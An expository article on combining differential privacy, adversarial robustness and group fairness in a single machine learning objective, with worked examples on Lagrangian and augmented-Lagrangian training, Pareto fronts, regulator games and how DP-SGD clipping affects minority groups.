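# Combining privacy, security and ethical constraints in one machine learning objective

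## The requirements and how each is defined

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them to make the function's errors small on a set of examples. Privacy, security and ethics add requirements to this process. Researchers have mostly studied these requirements separately, each with its own definitions and training methods. But a real system often has to meet several at once, and a defence against one risk can change a model's exposure to another, as Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) point out in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*.

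Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records to predict who has a certain disease. Nobody who obtains the model should be able to work out from it that a particular person was a patient. Nobody should be able to steer the diagnosis by tampering with a scan or the training records. The model should not miss the disease more often in one ethnic group than in another. Its predictions should also be accurate, a requirement the literature calls utility.

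Write the records as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is what the hospital knows about patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Let θ stand for all the parameters together and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the model's error on one record. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average error, the training loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

### Privacy

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who holds someone's record tries to tell whether that record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so a simple attack is to guess "member" whenever the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) falls below some threshold. If the hospital trained only on cancer patients, a correct guess of "member" reveals the person's diagnosis.

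Differential privacy (DP) limits all such attacks at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet. In the version that Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use, two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one of them is the other plus a single record. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible trained models,

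Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record makes no difference to the outcome.

To see what ε = 1 means, set δ = 0 and imagine an observer who knows every record except one, and who believes with probability p that the hospital used that last record. Desfontaines, in the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, works out how far this belief can move in terms of betting odds. Seeing the trained model multiplies the observer's odds, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, and so by at most e^ε. The new belief is therefore at most

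p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε)

For ε = 1, an observer's suspicion of 50% can grow to at most e/(1 + e), about 73%, and a suspicion of 10% to at most 23%. The bound weakens quickly as the budget ε grows. At ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can grow to 94%. At ε = 7, the bound hardly restricts the observer, because a suspicion of 50% can grow to 99.9%.

The definition can also be stated in terms of error rates, which Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, treat as the more basic form. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of the people outside the dataset as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the people in it. One can also attack models and infer a value of ε from the attack's successes and failures. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* offers a way to do this with less computation. It also notes that protection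 against practical attacks is typically much better than the guarantee, which has to hold against unrealistically strong adversaries, so a large ε means a weak guarantee but is not evidence of a leak.

Sarwate and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that publishes one record chosen at random from n. It satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n but completely exposes someone every time it runs, so researchers usually choose a δ far below 1/n.

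The same reported value of ε may also mean different things in different papers. Sarwate and colleagues define neighbours by replacing a record, while Ge and colleagues add or remove one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a budget of 1 under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only a budget of 2 under the replacement definition. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a patient visited the hospital five times and each visit is a separate record, a budget of 1 per record is a budget of 5 for the patient, and the observer's 73% becomes 99%. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes pitfalls in turning the mathematics into a working system, which it calls privacy hazards.

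### Tampering

Evasion happens after training. The attacker takes an input x with true label y and looks for an altered input x′ that the model gets wrong, subject to a limit on the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

A slight shift in the grey levels of an X-ray, too small for a radiologist to notice, might turn "diseased" into "healthy".

Poisoning happens before or during training. The attacker tampers with a fraction α of the training data, so the hospital trains on a dataset D̃ that differs from the true D in up to αn records. Duddu and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to lower the model's accuracy from those who want to plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen output. If enough of the training scans with a small mark in one corner are labeled "healthy", the model may learn to call any scan with that mark healthy, while it performs normally on the others.

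### Fairness between groups

Group fairness compares the model's decisions across groups defined by a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or ethnicity. Let ŷ = 1 mean that the model flags a patient for follow-up. Demographic parity requires the same rate of flags in each group:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, compares people who share the same true outcome Y:

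Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The condition equalizes true positive rates (the share of ill patients whom the model flags) when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. In practice, a designer lets the two sides differ by up to a slack γ.

A model can satisfy one of equalized odds and demographic parity while violating the other. Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, and that 300 are ill in group 0 and 100 in group 1. A perfect model flags 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, so it satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A second model flags 200 patients in each group. All 200 are ill in group 0, while in group 1 the model flags all 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones. This model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it misses a third of the ill patients in group 0 and none in group 1, so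 it violates equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out the perfect predictor and because it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other.

### What each requirement is a property of

The important difference between the requirements, when combining them in one objective, is the kind of mathematical object each restricts.

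Demographic parity and equalized odds restrict the trained model. Once θ is fixed, the gap between the groups is a number, g(θ), and anyone with the model and a suitable test set can estimate it. In the hospital's case the estimate needs only eight probabilities, one for each combination of decision, group and true outcome. Average harm works the same way. Score a language model's answers for harm, average the scores over a set of questions, and the result is again a number that depends on θ. So the trainer can write either requirement as a constraint:

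minimise L(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ γ

Such a constraint need not reduce accuracy much. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task but differ in fairness and robustness, which leaves the trainer some room to choose.

Resistance to evasion is also a function of θ, but one that takes a search to compute, because what counts is the worst alteration the attacker could find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build this worst case into the loss itself:

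minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ }

This is a min-max problem in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Adversarial training is the usual way to solve it approximately. For a neural network, the inner problem has many local maxima, so the alteration the search finds gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found maxima with very similar values. This is decent evidence that the search misses little, though they acknowledge that it cannot exclude an isolated worse point.

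Differential privacy restricts the training algorithm, and this makes it a different sort of requirement altogether. Fix two parameter vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, and consider two ways for the hospital to "train" a model:

- The coin algorithm never opens the data. It flips a fair coin and outputs θ₁ on heads and θ₂ on tails.
- The lookup algorithm checks whether one particular patient's record is in the dataset. It outputs θ₁ if the record is there and θ₂ if it is not.

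The coin algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0, since its output does not depend on anyone's record. The lookup algorithm outputs θ₁ with probability 1 when the record is present and with probability 0 when it is absent. DP then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is 1, whatever the value of ε. Yet both algorithms can output the same θ₁ from the same data. A penalty R(θ), even one that also depends on the training data, has the same value at θ₁ whichever algorithm ran, so no penalty on θ can express DP.

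Solving an objective exactly doesn't guarantee differential privacy either. A procedure that always returns the one best θ is deterministic, and if adding a single record changes its answer, it fails the definition for every δ below 1. Adding and removing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a deterministic algorithm passes only if it returns the same model whatever the data. A "single objective" with privacy is therefore an objective plus a restriction on how the trainer may solve it. For neural networks, that restriction is usually DP-SGD, gradient training that caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise.

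Penalties can still make privacy easier to achieve. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) solves a series of convex problems, each with a stronger penalty for moving away from the previous solution, and adds random noise to every solution. The penalty makes the solution less sensitive to any one record, but the privacy guarantee still requires the noise, which hides the influence that remains.

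It also follows that nobody can confirm DP by inspecting a released model. Bell and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if secure digital signatures exist, every DP training algorithm has a counterfeit that reveals the data to whoever holds a secret key, and no outsider can tell the two algorithms apart by submitting datasets and examining the resulting models. *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2023) proposes auditing released models with classifiers. In its experiments, the classifiers used only statistics of the weights to tell models trained with DP-SGD from models trained without it, even when the training datasets were ones they had not seen. But passing this audit would not guarantee DP, because the lookup algorithm could take as its θ₁ and θ₂ two models that somebody had earlier trained with DP-SGD on public data, and both would presumably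 pass.

Resistance to poisoning is also mostly a property of the training algorithm, since it concerns the models that training would produce from tampered datasets. The aim is to keep small the largest loss on clean data that any permitted tampered dataset D̃ could cause. DP provides a little of this resistance, because k added records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε) when δ = 0. With ε = 1 and ten added records, that factor is about 22,000, which is too weak a bound to rely on.

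Finally, encryption limits who can see the computation. If the hospital rents a server for training, it can compute on encrypted data or use a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware that, according to Ge and colleagues, keeps code and data confidential even if an intruder controls the operating system. Secure aggregation, which lets a server see the sum of several participants' updates but no single update, also belongs here. These tools need not change the trained model, so a recipient of the model can still run the same membership inference attack. DP-SGD on a central server protects patients from recipients of the model but does not stop the server's operator from reading the records. Ge and colleagues combine the two approaches, using trusted hardware to check that a company ran DP-SGD as declared. The company has a motive to cheat because the noise reduces accuracy.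 On their language model tasks, the check added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the running time of ordinary DP training.

### What "ethical constraint" covers

In this literature, an ethical constraint uses a measurable quantity, such as a gap between groups or an average harm score, to stand in for a moral requirement. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity, equalized odds and several other criteria are special cases of economic models of equality of opportunity, so a designer who picks one of them also adopts moral assumptions about which differences between people may justify different outcomes. Group statistics do not capture some kinds of fairness. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) lists individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, and causal fairness, which depends on how the sensitive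 attribute influences the decision.

Hardt and colleagues prove a limit of their own criterion, equalized odds. Two situations can have identical statistics for decisions, groups and outcomes but different causes, and our intuitions about what would be fair may differ too. No test based on those statistics can tell the two apart. The recorded outcome Y can also be wrong. If doctors used to overlook the disease in one group, the hospital's records list some ill patients as healthy, and a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes can satisfy equalized odds perfectly on those records. A ceiling on average harm has a similar limit, because the average can be low even when all of the harm falls on a few people.

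## Turning several goals into one training problem

Besides a low error, the hospital may want a small gap in flag rates between groups and a small loss under the worst alteration of a scan. Γ₁(θ), Γ₂(θ) and so on denote the quantities it wants to keep small. Gradient training reduces a single number, so the designer has to turn several goals into one. There are two standard ways to do this.

A weighted sum adds everything up, with weights that the designer fixes before training:

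minimise L(θ) + w₁Γ₁(θ) + w₂Γ₂(θ) + …

A constrained problem minimises the loss alone and puts a limit on each of the other quantities:

minimise L(θ) subject to Γ_j(θ) ≤ γ_j for every j

The designer first fixes the noise that the privacy budget ε requires and then solves one of these two problems with noisy gradients, so ε itself does not appear in either form.

The weighted sum is convenient because any code that minimises a loss can minimise it. But choosing a weight doesn't fix the result. With w = 2 on the fairness gap, each 0.01 reduction in the gap offsets 0.02 of extra loss, but the final gap is unknown before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the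 six largest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight. In a second task, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs.

### The Lagrangian, step by step

The usual way to train under limits is to let the weights change during training. The Lagrangian adds each violation to the loss at a price λ_j ≥ 0, called a multiplier:

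ℒ(θ, λ) = L(θ) + Σ_j λ_j (Γ_j(θ) − γ_j)

Solving the constrained problem is the same as minimising ℒ over θ against an opponent who sees θ and then picks the non-negative Lagrange multipliers that make ℒ as large as possible. If θ breaks a limit, the opponent can raise that limit's multiplier indefinitely, so ℒ has no upper bound. If θ respects every limit, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves L(θ).

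Gradient descent-ascent approximates this contest. It usually starts with all the prices at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Measure each Γ_j(θ) on a batch of data.
2. Update each price to max{0, λ_j + η_λ(Γ_j(θ) − γ_j)}, where η_λ is a step size.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers ℒ(θ, λ) fastest.

Suppose the fairness gap is 0.20, the limit is 0.12 and η_λ = 1. The multiplier λ rises by 0.08, so the next update to θ gives more weight to reducing the gap. λ keeps rising as long as the gap exceeds the limit. Once the gap is below 0.12, λ falls and training can focus more on reducing the error. If λ never stops growing, the model probably can't meet the limit.

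The third step is a training step on a weighted sum whose weights are the current multipliers, so training with fixed weights is the special case η_λ = 0. The step size affects how quickly training reaches the target, while a fixed weight determines which target it reaches. On the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid as the weights. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the weight that came closest, though a finer grid of weights would presumably narrow that difference. Each run took about 5% more computation. Others have used the same method to enforce fairness across 100 subgroups and, in Safe RLHF, to limit the harmfulness of a language model's answers. RaCO-DP is a differentially private version.

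Some limits are harder to impose than to write down. A flag rate counts decisions, so it changes in jumps as θ moves and has no useful gradient. Trainers substitute something smooth, such as the average predicted probability, but *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) points out that in general no theory guarantees that a model within the substitute limit is also within the original one. Requiring exact equality between groups is also difficult. One can write Γ = 0 as the two limits Γ ≤ 0 and −Γ ≤ 0, but according to *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), doing so invalidates the existing guarantees for constrained learning. Finally, a model that stays within a limit on the training data may exceed it on new patients, a problem that weighted sums share.

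### Three models and the duality gap

Suppose that training can return only three models:

- A has error 0.10 and unfairness 0.20.
- B has error 0.16 and unfairness 0.12.
- C has error 0.20 and unfairness 0.00.

None of these models is better than another on both goals, so they all lie on the Pareto front, the set of models for which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

A weighted sum with weight w on unfairness gives A a score of 0.10 + 0.20w, B a score of 0.16 + 0.12w and C a score of 0.20. B scores lower than A only if w is above 0.75, and lower than C only if w is below one third. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects B. The sum selects A when w is below 0.5 and C when w is above 0.5. The constrained problem with the limit "unfairness ≤ 0.12" does select B, because A exceeds the limit and C has a higher error than B.

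B cannot be reached because it lies above the straight line from A to C on a plot of error against unfairness. Each point on that line is a random mixture of A and C. If the hospital randomly assigns each patient to A with probability 60% or C with probability 40%, the expected unfairness is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 and the expected error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. This mixture meets the same limit as B with two percentage points less error.

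The same thing can happen when θ varies continuously. Ramirez and colleagues take the loss to be cos θ and the constrained quantity to be sin θ, with θ between 0 and π/2. Under the limit sin θ ≤ 0.6, the lowest possible loss is 0.8. But a weighted sum of the two functions always has its minimum at one of the two ends. At θ = π/2 the loss is 0 but sin θ is 1, which breaks the limit. At θ = 0 the limit is met but sin θ is 0, lower than it needs to be, and the loss rises to 1. With the correct multiplier, the Lagrangian has zero slope in θ at the constrained solution, but that point is a maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

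Now apply the Lagrangian to the three models, with the limit at 0.12. A exceeds the limit by 0.08, B meets it exactly, and C is 0.12 below it. For a given price λ, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is

q(λ) = min{ 0.10 + 0.08λ, 0.16, 0.20 − 0.12λ }

The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ that maximises q(λ). The maximum is 0.14, at λ = 0.5, where A and C tie. This dual optimum can never exceed the constrained optimum, which here is B's error of 0.16. The difference between the two, here 0.02, is called the duality gap. The dual optimum also equals the error of the 60:40 mixture, because maximising q(λ) solves a version of the problem in which the trainer may mix models.

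The gap also explains why Lagrangian training can oscillate. Suppose the trainer picks the best model at each value of the multiplier λ, then updates λ with η_λ = 1. At λ = 0 it picks A, which breaks the limit, so λ rises by 0.08 a step until it reaches 0.56. The trainer then switches to C, λ drops by 0.12 to 0.44, and the trainer picks A again. The choices then repeat in the cycle C, A, C, A, A, which never includes B. If training stops at an arbitrary step, the hospital gets either a model that breaks the limit or one with twice A's error. But the cycle contains A three times and C twice, so choosing at random among these five picks gives the 60:40 mixture. This is why some methods return a random mixture instead of the final model.

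A mixture has disadvantages of its own. The hospital has to keep several models running, and two patients with identical records can receive different answers. The hospital also cannot draw one model at the start and use it for everybody, because there is a 60% chance that model would be A.

If the loss and the constrained quantities are convex in θ, the gap disappears under mild conditions. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but the gap can still be small. If the error and unfairness measures are convex in the predictions, averaging the predictions of A and C in the ratio 60:40 gives one deterministic predictor that does at least as well as the mixture on both measures. A sufficiently rich class of models will contain that predictor or something close to it. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* finds that the ordinary Lagrangian has no gap for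 some rich classes of kernel models.

### Closing the gap with an augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian changes the penalty so that it can select B. If v is the violation Γ(θ) − γ, the ordinary penalty λv becomes λv + cv², where c is positive. When a model is far enough inside the limit that v is below −λ/(2c), the penalty stays at −λ²/(4c), so moving further inside doesn't reduce it. With λ = 0.5 and c = 5, the three models score as follows.

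| Model | Error | Violation v | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.172 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.140 | 0.188 |

B now has the lowest score, and that score equals its error, so the gap is gone. Geometrically, minimizing a weighted sum finds the first point where a straight line touches the front. The squared term bends that line enough to touch a point inside a dent in the front.

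Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, prove that this works for non-convex learning problems in general. Their first theorem is that the augmented problem has no duality gap if the losses meet certain continuity and boundedness conditions and the set of models that nearly satisfy the limits and have nearly optimal loss is closed and bounded. The optimal multiplier could still be infinite, so they also assume that the losses are twice differentiable in θ and that the constraints satisfy a regularity condition at the optimum. Networks with smooth activation functions meet the first of these assumptions, but the second is hard to check because the optimum isn't known in advance.

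They also give a guarantee for finite data. If every measured loss is within ζ of its true value for all models at once, the best model on the sample exceeds each true limit by at most ζ, and its true loss differs from the best achievable by an amount that shrinks to zero as ζ does. Earlier guarantees for neural networks contained an error term that more data could not eliminate, because they relied on the network class being rich enough to imitate mixtures.

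The last theorem concerns the oscillation. If the Lagrange multipliers approach their best values and each training round comes closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, then the models approach feasibility, and if the multipliers are also bounded, the models approach the optimum. The final model is then good enough to use without a mixture. But nobody can confirm that a neural network has reached a global minimum. The theorem removes the duality gap but not the ordinary difficulty of non-convex training. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives a more modest guarantee. Its algorithm stops when the limits hold approximately and the slope and curvature show no promising small step. One can check those conditions, but they don't rule out a much better model elsewhere.

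Boero and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They limited how much a prediction could change when only one protected attribute, such as gender, was altered. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers and violations oscillated, especially for the harder limits. The augmented version was smoother, and its final model was slightly more accurate and closer to the limits than the ordinary method's. The share of predictions that changed when gender was flipped fell from 7.6% to 1.5%, although it is unclear from the paper which model the 7.6% belongs to. A random mixture of the ordinary method's models did about as well as the augmented method's final model, as expected from the three-model example.

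This result comes from one small dataset, but it has some support from work on language models. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that the augmented version beat the ordinary one in fine-tuning with a separate limit for each training example. Ramirez and colleagues also found that the augmented method, or an equivalent damping of the multiplier updates, recovers the right answer in their sine and cosine problem for limits from 0.1 to 0.8. They advise starting with the ordinary Lagrangian and adding damping if it oscillates, since damping adds another setting to tune.

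### Mapping what is achievable

All of these methods require the designer to set the limits in advance. A designer who asks for a gap of 0.05 and ε = 1 may be asking for the impossible, or for much less than the data would allow. Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023), in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning*, argue that designers should map the front, where each point is a training configuration, before choosing.

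The PFairDP system varies the amount of noise, the cap on gradients, the batch size, the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of a preprocessing step that makes the groups' features more alike. Trying every combination would take too long, so PFairDP uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model that predicts accuracy, privacy budget and demographic parity gap from the settings. It then trains with the settings that have the largest expected improvement, adds the result to its data and repeats. Improvement is the increase in the volume of outcomes that are worse than some configuration already found, down to a fixed worst case. On both datasets tested, this volume was larger after 250 rounds than grid search or random search achieved with a similar or larger number of runs.

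One of these was Adult, a census dataset on which the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. About three quarters of the people in it do not, so a model that answers "no" for everyone is about 75% accurate and has no demographic parity gap. Two of PFairDP's configurations on Adult were these:

- 80.75% accuracy, with ε = 0.39 and a gap of 0.052
- 80.50% accuracy, with ε = 0.06 and a gap of 0.055

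The designer can cut the privacy budget to a sixth by giving up a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy and accepting a slightly wider gap. Someone who had fixed ε at 0.39 in advance would not have discovered this, which is a good reason to examine the Pareto front before setting limits.

However, a measured Pareto front shows only the trade-offs that one training pipeline achieved, and a better pipeline might improve on them. Ficiu and colleagues rebuilt a private and fair neural network whose designers had reported 83.0% accuracy on the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1. The rebuilt network reached 74.2%, slightly worse than predicting "no" for everyone.

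The search also weakens privacy. The ε beside each point covers a single training run, but the designer chooses a point after seeing the results of hundreds of runs on the same records. If the hospital published everything from 250 runs with ε = 0.1 each, adding the budgets would give a total ε of 25. Publishing only the chosen model reveals less, but its ε still does not account for the choice. Searching on public or synthetic data would avoid the problem, if the front on that data is similar.

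### Letting regulators set the limits

The people who want limits on a model are often not the people who train it. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game with three players. A fairness regulator announces a maximum gap γ, a privacy regulator announces a maximum budget ε, and a company builds the most accurate model it can. Each regulator fines the company in proportion to any excess over its limit. The company minimises the model's error plus the fines, converted into units of error. This is a weighted sum in which unfairness and privacy loss count only above their limits.

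Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with existing methods for private and fair training, mostly on photographs of faces. The players shared an estimate of the front and took turns moving along it, and after each round the simulation trained a new model to correct the estimate. Without fines, the company always ended up with a model that broke at least one of the limits. When the fines were too low, it broke the fairness limit by about 6 percentage points in many games, which let it answer more queries. The regulators then tripled both fines, which ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger. A further increase in the privacy fine corrected those. The regulators raised each fine by hand while the company broke the corresponding limit, much as gradient descent-ascent raises multipliers automatically.

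The order of moves also mattered. When the company moved first, its models were 5 percentage points more accurate on average and the gap was only 0.02 wider, but ε was higher by 4. Raising ε by 4 multiplies the bound on an observer's betting odds by e⁴, or about 55. The paper concludes that regulators should announce their limits before companies build.

That advice is sensible, but the numbers come from simulated companies on a few image tasks, and Yaghini and colleagues expect the front to differ from task to task. The privacy regulator's job is also harder in practice than in the game, because estimating ε from outside is nearly impossible, as they acknowledge. Their simulated regulator trains models on similar data to see what budget the task seems to need, but a real one would have to inspect the training itself.

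### Letting people choose among the options

In *FAIRPLAI*, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) leave the choice to the people responsible for the decision. Their system trains models at several privacy budgets and fairness thresholds, and the users choose a fairness criterion and how strict to be. "Strict" fairness means a gap of at most 0.03 and "moderate" at most 0.05, while "strong" privacy means a budget between 0.5 and 1. The system discards the models outside these limits, offers the most accurate of the rest, and records the choice and its rationale so that an auditor can see what the users asked for.

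With ε fixed at 1, the selected models met both the fairness and accuracy targets on three of five datasets. On a dataset of school students, the fairness gap was 0.06 against a target of 0.05. On a diabetes dataset, the model missed both targets, with a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.05 and an accuracy of 76% instead of 78%. Sanchez and colleagues report 82% accuracy for the selected model on Adult, but in another comparison their fair and private model reaches only 51% there, below the 75% from always answering "no". They do not explain the difference, so the successes should be treated with some caution.

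They also tested whether people could match a set of limits to the right plain-language description, and participants did so 91% of the time. This is useful evidence that people can distinguish the descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the participants understood the consequences. According to the description for ε = 1, an observer "cannot confidently tell" whether someone's data was used, but an observer who was already 90% sure could become 96% sure.

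### Weights, limits and strict priorities

Whether to use a weight or a limit depends on the goal. Weights suit goals that people are willing to trade against each other. If a smaller gap is always somewhat better and no particular value is special, any limit is arbitrary. A limit also gives no credit for improvement beyond it, even when that improvement would add very little error. Suppose the hospital could train a fourth model with error 0.161 and unfairness 0.01. Under the limit of 0.12, the trainer would still return B because its error is a tenth of a percentage point lower. With a weighted sum, a weight of only w = 0.1 would be enough for the trainer to return the new model instead.

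The weights given to different goals rarely have the effect they appear to have. In *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Pagliari, Hill and colleagues (2024) searched for models that did well on accuracy, fairness, privacy, interpretability and carbon emissions. On the Adult dataset, the model they selected under "equal importance" had 76.7% accuracy and no measurable fairness gap, the same figures as the model they selected for fairness alone. Answering "no" for everyone would give roughly the same result. The most accurate model reached 86.1%.

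Hard limits suit requirements that somebody has to answer for. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a limit is a claim about the model that is true or false, so outsiders can check it and object to it. Everyone can see when a limit is relaxed from 0.05 to 0.10, but lowering a weight to the same effect looks like routine tuning. This seems to be the best reason to prefer limits for fairness and harm, and it would hold even if weights could reach every point on the Pareto front. However, the limit must be achievable, and a list of limits alone gives no guidance when it isn't.

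Under a strict priority order, which Sanchez and colleagues list as the "lexicographic" option, the trainer optimises the first goal, then uses the second only to choose among models that tie on the first, and so on. This suits someone who thinks that no amount of accuracy could justify a privacy violation. Taken literally, though, it is too strong, because exact ties are rare and the second goal would hardly ever matter. A trainer who puts privacy first would choose ε = 0 and a model that ignores the data. Minimising unfairness first in the three-model example gives C, and would still give C if B's unfairness were 0.001. In a workable version, the trainer ranks the limits instead, meeting the privacy limit first, then getting as close as possible to the fairness limit, and only then reducing the error. On the diabetes dataset, where no selected model met every target, such a ranking would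 at least have shown which target to give up.

An optimiser can't justify preferring one point on the front to another. Vidal and Ferry observe that accuracy can't justify the choice between equally accurate models. Similarly, being on the front can't justify the choice of a point, since every point on it is best for some purpose. Yaghini and colleagues suggest picking the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply, but its location depends on how the axes are scaled, and plotting log ε instead of ε moves it. Going from C to A prevents ten errors per hundred patients but opens a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. To decide whether that is acceptable, one would want to know things the plot doesn't show: which patients the errors fall on, what a missed diagnosis does to them compared with a false alarm, and whether they would agree to the exchange.

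## How private training treats minority groups

DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones because of how it computes each gradient step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed the version in common use in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They considered adding noise only to the final parameters, but there is generally no useful known bound on how much one record can change a neural network's parameters. The noise would therefore have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. DP-SGD instead limits each record's influence at every step.

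### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD repeats six steps:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the n records enters it independently with probability q, so a batch has qn records on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for every record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than C keeps its direction but shrinks to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
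4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by qn and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

One patient's record can change the sum in step 4 by at most C, and the noise makes changes of that size hard to detect. A larger σ increases privacy but makes the steps less accurate.

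The accounting method in step 6 greatly affects the reported budget. Abadi and colleagues treat the privacy loss of a step as a random quantity, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition of DP. The logarithms of its moments add up from step to step, and their "moments accountant" converts the total into ε at the end. With q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34. An observer's betting odds can grow by a factor of 3.5 under the first figure and about 11,000 under the second. With the noise fixed, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

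### What clipping does to a small group

Suppose a batch contains 95 patients from a majority group, for whom the model already predicts fairly well, and five from a minority group, for whom it predicts badly. Each majority gradient has norm 0.5, each minority gradient has norm 10, and the two groups pull θ in exactly opposite directions. Without clipping, the minority's total pull is 5 × 10 = 50 and the majority's is 95 × 0.5 = 47.5, so the step slightly favours the minority. Clipping each gradient to a norm of at most C = 1 leaves the majority's pull at 47.5 but reduces the minority's to 5.

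Training for longer doesn't fix this, because clipping also changes the model that training converges to. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted by squared error, and the right answer is 0 for the majority and 10.5 for the minority. At θ = 0.5, the gradients have the same sizes as in the example. Ordinary training ends at the average of the 100 answers, 0.525. Clipped training ends where the majority's total gradient, 95θ, is equal in size to the minority's clipped total, 5. This gives θ ≈ 0.053, so clipping reduces the minority's influence on the result by nine tenths.

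The noise makes matters worse. With σ = 4 and C = 1, its standard deviation along the line between the two groups is 4, which is nearly as large as the minority's pull of 5 but only about a twelfth of the majority's. Raising C to 10 would leave every gradient intact, but the standard deviation would be 40, and the two pulls would differ by only 2.5. Counting each minority patient ten times wouldn't help either, because one patient could then move the sum by 10 instead of 1, and the same privacy guarantee would require ten times the noise.

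The example exaggerates the conflict, because real gradients have many coordinates and rarely point in exactly opposite directions. But it shows that gradient length matters as well as group size. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 finding by Xu and others that DP-SGD can hurt even an over-represented group more than other groups if its gradients are longer on average.

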